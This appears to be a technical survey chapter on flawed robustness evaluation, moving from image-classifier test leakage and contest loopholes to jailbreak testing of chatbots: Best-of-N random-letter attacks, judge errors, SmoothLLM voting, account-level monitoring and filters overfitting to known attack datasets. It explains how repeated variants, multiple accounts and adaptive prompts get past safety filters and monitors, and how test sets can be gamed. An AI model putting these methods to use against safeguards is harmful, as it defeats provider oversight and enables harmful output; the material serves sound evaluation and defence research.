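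A developer should therefore run the same duplicate search on generated images as on collected ones. By the formula above, if copies of 1% of the test images reached the training set and robust accuracy is about 50%, the copies inflate the score by at most half a percentage point.

Purification defences such as DiffPure carry a related risk, because a diffusion model that has memorised a test image may turn an attacked version of it back into the original. The defence then works like the lookup table on that image, so its success doesn't show that it can clean a new photograph.

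### Defences with a huge image store

Some defences store images explicitly. Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, built one with up to 50 billion images. For each input image, the defence finds the 50 stored images with the most similar features and averages the labels that a network has already predicted for them, giving more weight to predictions in which one class clearly leads. The researchers hoped that an altered deer photograph would still have ordinary deer photographs as its neighbours.

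They tested the defence on ImageNet with PGD attacks designed without accounting for the defence. Each perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm was 6% of the image's. The attacker used the same network as the defence in the third column and a smaller one in the last.

| Store | Clean accuracy | Attack made on the same network | Attack made on a smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
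| 1.3 million ImageNet training images | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| 100 million Flickr images | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| 1 billion images with relevant hashtags | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| 50 billion unselected images | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

For images chosen in the same way, accuracy rose by a roughly constant number of points each time the store doubled. A larger store contains more pictures of similar things, but it is also more likely to contain copies of the test photographs. The paper's main text doesn't describe a search for copies, so it is unclear how much any copies contributed to the rise.

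A single copy of a test image would affect the result less here than in the lookup table, because the store holds the network's own predictions instead of the correct labels, and the copy is only one of 50 neighbours. But a popular photograph may appear many times in 50 billion images. Deleting all copies of the test images from the store and repeating the attack would show whether they affect the result.

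The defence did much worse against attackers who knew about it. Dubey and colleagues built an attack that pushes an image's features away from those of its neighbours. When the attack used the defender's own store of a billion images, the defence had only limited robustness. When the attacker and defender each had a store of 500 million images, accuracy fell quickly as the overlap between the stores grew. The defence therefore relies on keeping the store secret. Dubey and colleagues accept that this is insecure against a white-box attacker but consider it practical in some real settings.

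### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Letting attackers supply new images is one way to keep a model from having seen the test. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that worked this way. A model had to decide whether a picture showed a bird or a bicycle, or abstain, and attackers could submit any picture. The contest's announcement, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018), suggests photographs, 3D renderings, edited images and the output of generative models.

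An attack succeeded if the human judges agreed unanimously that the picture showed one of the two classes and the model confidently gave the other label. A single success broke the defence. Attackers had the model's weights and all of its code. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money.

To enter, a defence had to meet four conditions:

- It had to label at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures correctly and could abstain only on the rest. The organisers called this the eligibility set.
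- It had to withstand every adversarial image that anyone had already submitted.
- It had to process at least one image a minute on a standard graphics card.
- Its code had to be readable and its results reasonably easy to reproduce.

These conditions allow a defence to make random predictions and store past queries, and a minute per image is enough time for many rounds of purification. However, the organisers planned to re-run every submitted attack before awarding the main prize, which would have put a randomised defence at a disadvantage by giving it more chances to make an error.

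Before the main contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. They expected many entries to beat these attacks without being robust, and showed how with a few lines of code. Their example adds random noise to each image and replaces the confidence scores with 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the other. The noise keeps shifting the border between the classes, which defeats the Boundary Attack. The all-or-nothing scores defeat SPSA, which estimates gradients from small changes in the scores. Brown and colleagues point out that this kind of trick does not work against the third attack, which tries many rotations and shifts by brute force.

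In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a network that made no errors in its most confident 80% of answers under any of the warm-up attacks. The organisers began checking the entry and preparing the full contest, which seems never to have opened. The rules are therefore useful as a design, but no results show how well they work.

### Recognising the eligibility images

The rules have an apparent loophole. A model could learn to recognise the eligibility images, label those correctly and abstain on everything else. Such a model would be useless, but it would pass the 80% requirement, and no attacker could break it because it would never give a confident answer to a new picture.

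The organisers' first protection was to keep the eligibility set private. They also reserved the right to run further tests for overfitting to it, citing a Baidu team that was barred from an AI competition in 2015. They did not say what the tests would be, but a simple one would be to run the model on 100 new clean pictures. A legitimate entry would label about 80 of them, while one that only recognised the eligibility images would abstain on nearly all.

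The organisers planned to publish successful and unsuccessful attack images every week, so a developer could also meet the requirement to withstand earlier attacks by storing these images and abstaining whenever one came back. Language-model filters that memorise known prompts use the same shortcut. It would gain little in this contest, since attackers could always send new images.

### What repeated submissions reveal

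A private test set does not stay secret if developers can submit many entries and see the exact score each time. Suppose the set contains 1,000 pictures, half birds and half bicycles. A developer who has never seen them submits a model that chooses each label from a hash of the image, so its answers are random but repeatable. It will score close to 50%, slightly above or below by chance. If it scores below, the developer reverses all its answers to score above 50%.

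After this correction, each random model is right on about 51.3% of the private pictures on average. The developer then combines $k$ such models by majority vote. The expected accuracy on the private set is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(2\sqrt{\frac{k}{2\pi n}}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of pictures. With $n=1{,}000$, a hundred submissions give about 60%, and around 1,100 give 80%, enough to meet the contest's requirement. The combined model has learned nothing about birds or bicycles and is right half the time on new pictures.

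This trick depends on exact scores. If the organisers reveal only whether an entry reached 80%, each random model fails and the developer learns nothing. A developer with a model near the threshold could still change its answers on one group of pictures and see whether it passes, but each submission would reveal at most one bit, compared with up to ten for an exact score on 1,000 pictures.

The contest rules limited each team to ten attacks a day but allowed anyone to submit a defence at any time. Developers are more likely to fit their models to the test set by accident than on purpose. This happens gradually when they keep whichever version scores best, as when they choose checkpoints by test score. It can also happen across a whole field when many teams tune their methods on the same public images.

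### Keeping the test independent

The most direct remedy is for the tester to collect new test images after the developer has finalised the model. A few dozen would expose the lookup table, whose robust accuracy would fall from 100% to 0%. Detecting small effects takes far more images. If a model has 50% robust accuracy, its scores on two independent sets of 10,000 images can easily differ by 1.4 points by chance, so comparing them could not reliably detect one point of inflation.

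New images may also be harder than the old ones, as the replacements in ciFAIR seem to have been. The tester should run a second model that has certainly not seen the old test set. If both models lose five points of accuracy on the new images, the images are probably harder. If only the model under test loses accuracy, it has probably memorised some of the old images.

A duplicate search should cover every source that could have brought test images into the system, including extra data, pre-training data, generated images and any data store the defence uses. It needs to compare features as well as pixels, and a person should inspect the closest pairs. Removing duplicates before training is best. If the model is already trained, the tester can report robust accuracy with and without the affected test images, which requires no retraining.

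When a test accepts repeated submissions, organisers can limit the number of entries, return only a pass or fail, and keep a separate set of images for one final test. Developers can take a similar precaution by making all their choices on a validation set and using the test set only once.

The tester can also try attacks that the developer did not use in training. The lookup table protects only the area within $\varepsilon$ of each stored image, so rotating the deer photograph by a few degrees, or allowing slightly larger changes to its pixels, leaves only the undefended network. A stronger attack of the same type can also help. Rice and colleagues describe how a network trained against a one-step attack can learn to resist only that attack, a failure that PGD reveals even on the training images. However, a poor score against a new type of attack does not prove memorisation, because networks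 trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks without the test images are often weak against other kinds of change too. The tester again needs to compare the model with one that has not seen the test images.

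## The same problems in language-model systems

Chatbots combine the randomness, state and memorisation that distort tests of image classifiers. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it later. Its provider may monitor whole conversations and accounts, which makes the system stateful. Developers also train safety filters on known attack prompts, so a filter can pass a test by recognising prompts similar to its training examples.

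A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, that makes it act for the attacker instead of the user. For both, testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack works.

### Refused once, answered later

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible token $i$ a score $z_i$ and draws the next one with probability

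$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how often the model picks a token other than the top one. At zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score. Suppose an answer can start with either "Sorry" or "Sure", and "Sorry" scores 4 points higher. At a temperature of 1, the model starts with "Sure" 1.8% of the time, so 100 tries have an 84% chance of producing at least one such answer. At a temperature of 0.5, that chance falls to 3%.

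In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests got more than one label. The table shows the share of requests whose label changed between seeds at the same temperature.

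| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Not all of these changes are dangerous, since a change from refusal to partial answer also counts, and some come from labelling errors. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. 89.3% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were.

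At a temperature of 1, a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the verdict from many samples 90.3% of the time. Larsen therefore recommends taking more samples at higher temperatures. A verdict from many samples measures the model's usual behaviour, but an attacker may need only one answer that the model would usually refuse to give. If a model refuses a request 18 times out of 20, the majority verdict is "refused", but someone who asks 20 times can expect about two answers.

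### Temperature zero in practice

Setting the temperature to zero removes the sampling, but a deployed model may still give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

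A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The number of users changes constantly, so the same prompt can get slightly different token scores. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues the answer from a different token. Only the size of the batch matters here, unlike in test-time batch normalisation, where the content of neighbouring images could change a label.

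A blog post, *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, describes one of the lab's tests, in which a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests. The answers all had the same first 102 tokens. How often outputs vary depends on the model. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature zero, and Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth of the time. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) also reports that some models' answers varied at temperature zero.

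*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics cards also affect a model's answers. The problem is worst for reasoning models, where a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of thought.

Operators can remove this variation if they accept slower serving. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software whose results do not depend on the batch, with an average slowdown of about 34%. The software also accepts a seed for each request, which lets a tester repeat an answer at any temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed alone is not enough, because it fixes the sampling but not the rounding. Identical outputs are still not the norm, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes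 variation at temperature zero both in production and in offline tests.

### Success after k attempts

Suppose each independent attempt on request $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$. Over $n$ requests, the expected success rate after $k$ attempts is

$$A_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^k\Big],$$

which is one minus the $N$-try accuracy used for randomised classifiers. As with those classifiers, the single-attempt rate $A_1$ does not determine $A_k$. An $A_1$ of 1% becomes 63% after 100 attempts if every request has $p_i=1\%$, but stays at 1% if the attack always works on the same 1% of requests and never on the rest.

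*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) showed how much repeated attempts can raise an attack's success rate. The attack makes random changes to the letters of a request and sends new variants until one gets a harmful answer. It was tested on 159 requests, with up to 10,000 variants each, at a temperature of 1. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time, while the attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 variants and on 78% within 10,000. Against GPT-4o, it reached 89% within 10,000. These models date from 2024, so the figures are better evidence of how success grows with attempts than of success rates against current models.

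Most of the gain came from varying the prompt. On GPT-4o, 500 variants succeeded on 56% of requests, about 22 times the rate from sending the unaltered request 500 times. At temperature zero, repeating an unaltered request barely helped, but the full attack still worked. Its success rate fell by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Setting the temperature to zero therefore removes only part of the randomness, because the rest comes from the attacker's changes to the prompt.

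*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) treats the number of prompt variants and the number of answers to each variant as separate budgets. Suppose 1% of variants always work and the rest never do. Sampling 100 answers to one variant succeeds 1% of the time, while sampling one answer to each of 100 variants succeeds 63% of the time. If every variant works 1% of the time, both methods succeed 63% of the time. For the same total number of answers, new variants therefore do at least as well as repeats, and a tester who only resamples a fixed prompt may underestimate the risk.

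A prompt that succeeds once may fail when the attacker sends it again. Hughes and colleagues resampled their successful prompts 100 times at a temperature of 1, and the prompts worked 46.0% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14.9% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The search stops at its first success, so it often selects prompts that succeeded by chance, just as AutoAttack stores images that a randomised classifier got wrong by chance. An attacker who wants a reusable prompt therefore has to test it further, although a single success is enough for an attacker who needs only one harmful answer.

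### Predicting large numbers of attempts

Running 10,000 attempts on every request takes a lot of computation, so researchers try to predict the result from fewer. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve $-\log A_k=a k^{-b}$ to the results of the first 1,000 attempts, and its predictions for the full budgets of 7,200 or 10,000 were off by 4.6 percentage points on average.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a similar curve from how the $p_i$ vary between requests. They assume that the $p_i$ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The share of requests that survive $k$ attempts is then

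$$1-A_k=\int_0^1(1-p)^k\,\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\,dp=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. Suppose 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts. If $\alpha=0.4$, ten times as many attempts reduce the surviving 40% by a factor of $10^{-0.4}$, to about 16%, so the success rate rises to 84%. If $\alpha=0.2$, it rises only to 75%. The paper describes a small $\alpha$ as a sign of fast growth, but its own formula implies the opposite.

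The table compares predictions made from 100 attempts with the success rates measured after 1,000 attempts on GPT-4.1 mini. The simple prediction uses each request's observed success rate as its $p_i$. The two judges are separate programs that classify each answer as harmful or not.

| Attack | Judge | Measured | Simple prediction | Beta prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated suffixes | HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
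| Machine-generated suffixes | Language model | 72.2% | 58.9% | 70.0% |
| Random letter changes | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Random letter changes | Language model | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Rewriting by a trained model | HarmBench classifier | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| Rewriting by a trained model | Language model | 98.4% | 90.3% | 97.9% |

The simple method underestimates the success rate because it assigns zero probability to any request that did not succeed in the first 100 attempts. Across all their tests, including those on a Llama model, Feng and colleagues reduced the average error from 12.04 points to 1.66. The best attack also depended on the number of attempts. Under the HarmBench classifier, random letter changes did worse than machine-generated suffixes on a single attempt but better after 15.

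Some requests may never succeed, and a Beta distribution cannot represent them. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many failed on all 100. To fit these results, the paper adds a group of requests with $p_i$ exactly zero, which puts a ceiling on the success rate. A hundred failed attempts are weak evidence for such a ceiling, because a request with $p_i=0.1\%$ has a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row but will almost certainly succeed within 10,000 attempts.

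Biroli disputes the power law itself, arguing that its exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows. Biroli's alternative has five parameters and predicts results at 10,000 variants from results at 100 or fewer. The evidence comes from five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters each. Most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a chatbot's users cannot do. Extrapolation is useful for planning a test, but these disagreements make it risky to use in place of one.

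Stopping at the first success also makes $p_i$ harder to estimate. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out that the Best-of-N data came from searches that stopped this way, not from a fixed number of independent attempts. Estimating $p_i$ as one divided by the number of attempts needed gives a value that is too high on average. When the true value is 1%, the estimate averages about 4.7%.

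A single success rate also doesn't show how much effort an attack took. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes that the standard rate counts a success on the first query the same as one that uses the whole budget. A curve of success against attempts shows the difference.

### When the judge is wrong

An image test compares the classifier's label with a known correct label. A chatbot test needs a judge to decide whether an answer is harmful, and automated judges often disagree. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three such judges on 50 harmful requests. The first, a keyword judge, counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak. The second, a trained classifier, gives each answer a risk score. The third, the language model Qwen3-30B, checks for refusal and rates how specific and convincing the answer is.

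The first three rows of the table give success rates averaged over three small open models. The last row covers only Llama 2 7B, which answered each unaltered request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8.

| Attack | Keyword judge | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional stories | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
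| Unaltered request, 100 tries | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Of eight attacks, translation had the highest success rate under the keyword judge and the lowest under Qwen3-30B. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of one model's answers to the translation attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. An informal manual review put the success rate for the unaltered requests at about 42%. Llama 2's single-attempt rate on the same requests was 0% under all three judges, so repeated attempts did produce harmful answers, though far fewer than the keyword judge counted.

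Repeated attempts magnify the effect of a judge's errors. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers. If these errors are independent, the measured success rate is 63% after 100 attempts and nearly 100% after 1,000. A false alarm can also end the search before it finds a real success. Hughes and colleagues therefore reviewed every flagged answer by hand, and found that some of their success curves levelled off because of corrections to false alarms.

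A judge that samples its verdicts can also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis and colleagues ran the judge ten times and counted a success only if all ten verdicts were "harmful". At a judge temperature of 0, the repeated verdicts always agreed. One attack's measured success fell from 86% at temperature 0 to 32% at temperature 1. The paper's introduction describes this 54-point change as an increase, but the detailed results show a decrease. The evaluation set had only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moved the score by ten points.

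A judge that correctly calls a harmful answer harmful 90% of the time does so ten times in a row only 35% of the time, so requiring ten matching verdicts would reject most true successes. A majority vote would reduce the noise and keep most of them. Repeated verdicts on one answer measure the judge's inconsistency, but measuring how often the model gives a harmful answer requires repeated answers to the same request.

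### Voting over altered prompts

SmoothLLM applies the idea of randomised smoothing to chatbots. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and gets an answer to every copy. It then checks whether most of the answers comply or refuse, and returns one from the majority. Attack prompts that an algorithm has tuned character by character tend to stop working when some characters change.

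Best-of-N attacks a model using random changes similar to those SmoothLLM uses to defend one. The attacker needs only one variant to work, whereas SmoothLLM follows the majority. Suppose 30% of the altered copies of a prompt would get a harmful answer. With 11 copies, harmful answers are the majority 7.8% of the time. An attacker who can resubmit the prompt 20 times has an 80% chance of at least one success.

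The vote can also help the attacker. If 70% of the altered copies would get a harmful answer, a majority vote over 11 copies raises the success rate to 92%. A request written in ordinary language may succeed on that many copies, because it usually stays readable after a few misspellings. Testing SmoothLLM only on stored prompts tuned against the undefended model therefore has the same flaw as testing purification on images made for the bare classifier. A useful test attacks the whole system, counts its votes as the operator would, and reports the success rate for several different numbers of attempts.

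### Monitoring across conversations

Most jailbreak tests send each prompt as if it came from a new user, so they cannot measure a monitor that looks for patterns across an account's requests. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of an attacker's requests and 1% of harmless ones as weakly suspicious. A single-prompt test would record a 5% detection rate, which would make the monitor look nearly useless. But if the provider reviews any account with at least four flags among its latest 100 requests, it will review 74% of attackers and 1.8% of harmless customers, assuming the flags are independent.

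The same test can also make a system look safer than it is, because a request may be harmful only in combination with others. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) presents a benchmark for attackers who hide their purpose by spreading it across requests. To test defences against them, a tester has to score the whole sequence of requests. The score should reflect whether the attacker got the help they wanted and whether the monitor detected the pattern in time. The test also needs long harmless conversations to measure false alarms, since a monitor that flags everyone would catch every attacker.

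Alarms are unreliable here too when attacks are rare. If 100 of a million accounts belong to attackers, the monitor in the example flags 74 of them and about 18,000 harmless customers. Providers might send flagged accounts to a more careful review instead of closing them, so a test should report errors at each stage.

Monitoring also changes what a success rate after $k$ attempts means. The result for 10,000 Best-of-N variants assumes that nobody stops the attacker. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account closed. The attacker then has a 17% chance of succeeding before one account is closed, but an 84% chance of succeeding at least once with ten accounts. As with image monitors, a test should therefore count accounts as well as queries. Similarity detectors like those for images could catch repeated variants of one request,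 but related requests may share almost no wording, so a language monitor has to assess meaning and purpose.

### Filters that recognise old attacks

Many providers use filters to block harmful prompts before they reach a model, or harmful answers before they reach the user. Developers commonly train a filter on public collections of attacks and test it on other prompts from the same collections. The test prompts are new to the filter but share the style and source of the training prompts. A filter could therefore pass this test by recognising the style of each collection, although a lookup table of exact prompts would fail.

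*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured the effect with 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. It trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four language models, then tested each classifier on a dataset left out of training. Standard testing, which mixes all the datasets, gave an AUC between 8.0 and 16.5 points higher than testing on the left-out datasets. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt. If the standard AUC is 97%, a 12-point drop means the classifier orders 15% of these pairs wrongly instead of 3%.

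The paper also found shortcuts that could explain the gap. Between 28% and 44% of the features that mattered most to the classifiers depended on particular datasets. A separate classifier identified the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. If one dataset contains only attacks and another only harmless questions, a classifier can get the right answer just by recognising the dataset.

Leaving one type of attack out of the training data can be an easier test than leaving out a dataset. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) left out several attack types, one at a time. The filter remained nearly perfect on types that resembled others still in the data. It did worst on appeals to ethics, the type least like the rest, and an average over all types would hide this weakness.

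*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes training on four sources and testing on five others. This is a better design than a random split, but datasets with different names may still share prompts, so the tester should also search for near-duplicates across sources. Larsen did this when combining two well-known collections, removing any request that closely matched one already kept.

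The label "out-of-distribution", which is supposed to mean that test data differ from the training data, can also mislead. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that its answer filters did better on a test set with this label than on ordinary test data. The prompts in that set used alterations that were new to the prompt filter, but the answers were not necessarily new to the answer filters. Some of the jailbreaks may also have made the model's answers worse and so easier to detect. The higher score is therefore not evidence that the filters handle new attacks better.

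### Fixed prompts and adaptive attackers

Even a dataset the filter has never seen is a fixed list of prompts. Its writers did not know which defence they would face, so the test resembles a transfer attack on an image classifier. It measures how well the defence handles existing attacks, but not how well it handles an attacker who can study the system's responses and search for a prompt that gets through.

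*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacker can adapt to the defence, as with a fixed image classifier. Training a filter on earlier successful prompts does not remove this advantage, because the attacker can adapt to the retrained filter. A developer should therefore report results on held-out datasets separately from results under adaptive attack, since a good score on the datasets does not imply a good score under attack.

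Even a simple adaptive attack can succeed. Best-of-N does not use failed attempts to guide later ones, yet it succeeded on 52% of requests against a Llama model protected by circuit breaking, a defence that interrupts harmful processing inside the model. It reached 67% against Cygnet, a commercial system, after Hughes and colleagues tuned the system prompt. A test with one prompt per request would have missed most of these successful attacks.

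### Where the comparison with images breaks down

Image tests usually limit how far each colour value may change, which defines a precise set of altered images. Language has no such agreed limit. Changing one letter can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a complete rewrite can preserve it. An attacker may also add a story, translate the request or spread it over a conversation. A limit on the number of changed characters would exclude most of these attacks.

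Language-model systems therefore have no single counterpart to robust accuracy at 8/255. A tester can limit the number of queries, accounts, conversation turns or hours of work, but these limits restrict the attacker's effort, not which prompts are allowed. Two defences tested with 100 attempts each are comparable only if the attacks and requests are also comparable. A certificate of robustness to small character changes would not cover a rewritten request.

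For an image classifier, one confirmed adversarial example within the limit proves a failure, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. For a chatbot, a judge decides whether an attack succeeded, and that decision may be wrong. The measured attack success rate can be too low because the attack was weak, or too high because the judge was wrong, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true rate.

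Careful people may disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. Hughes and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete, while Nguyen and colleagues, who used Qwen3-30B as the judge, also required the answer to be specific and convincing. Some prompt injections are easier to score, because a program can check whether the model took a forbidden action, such as sending a file to the attacker. For harmful text, the tester has to state the standard and check a sample of both successes and failures by hand.
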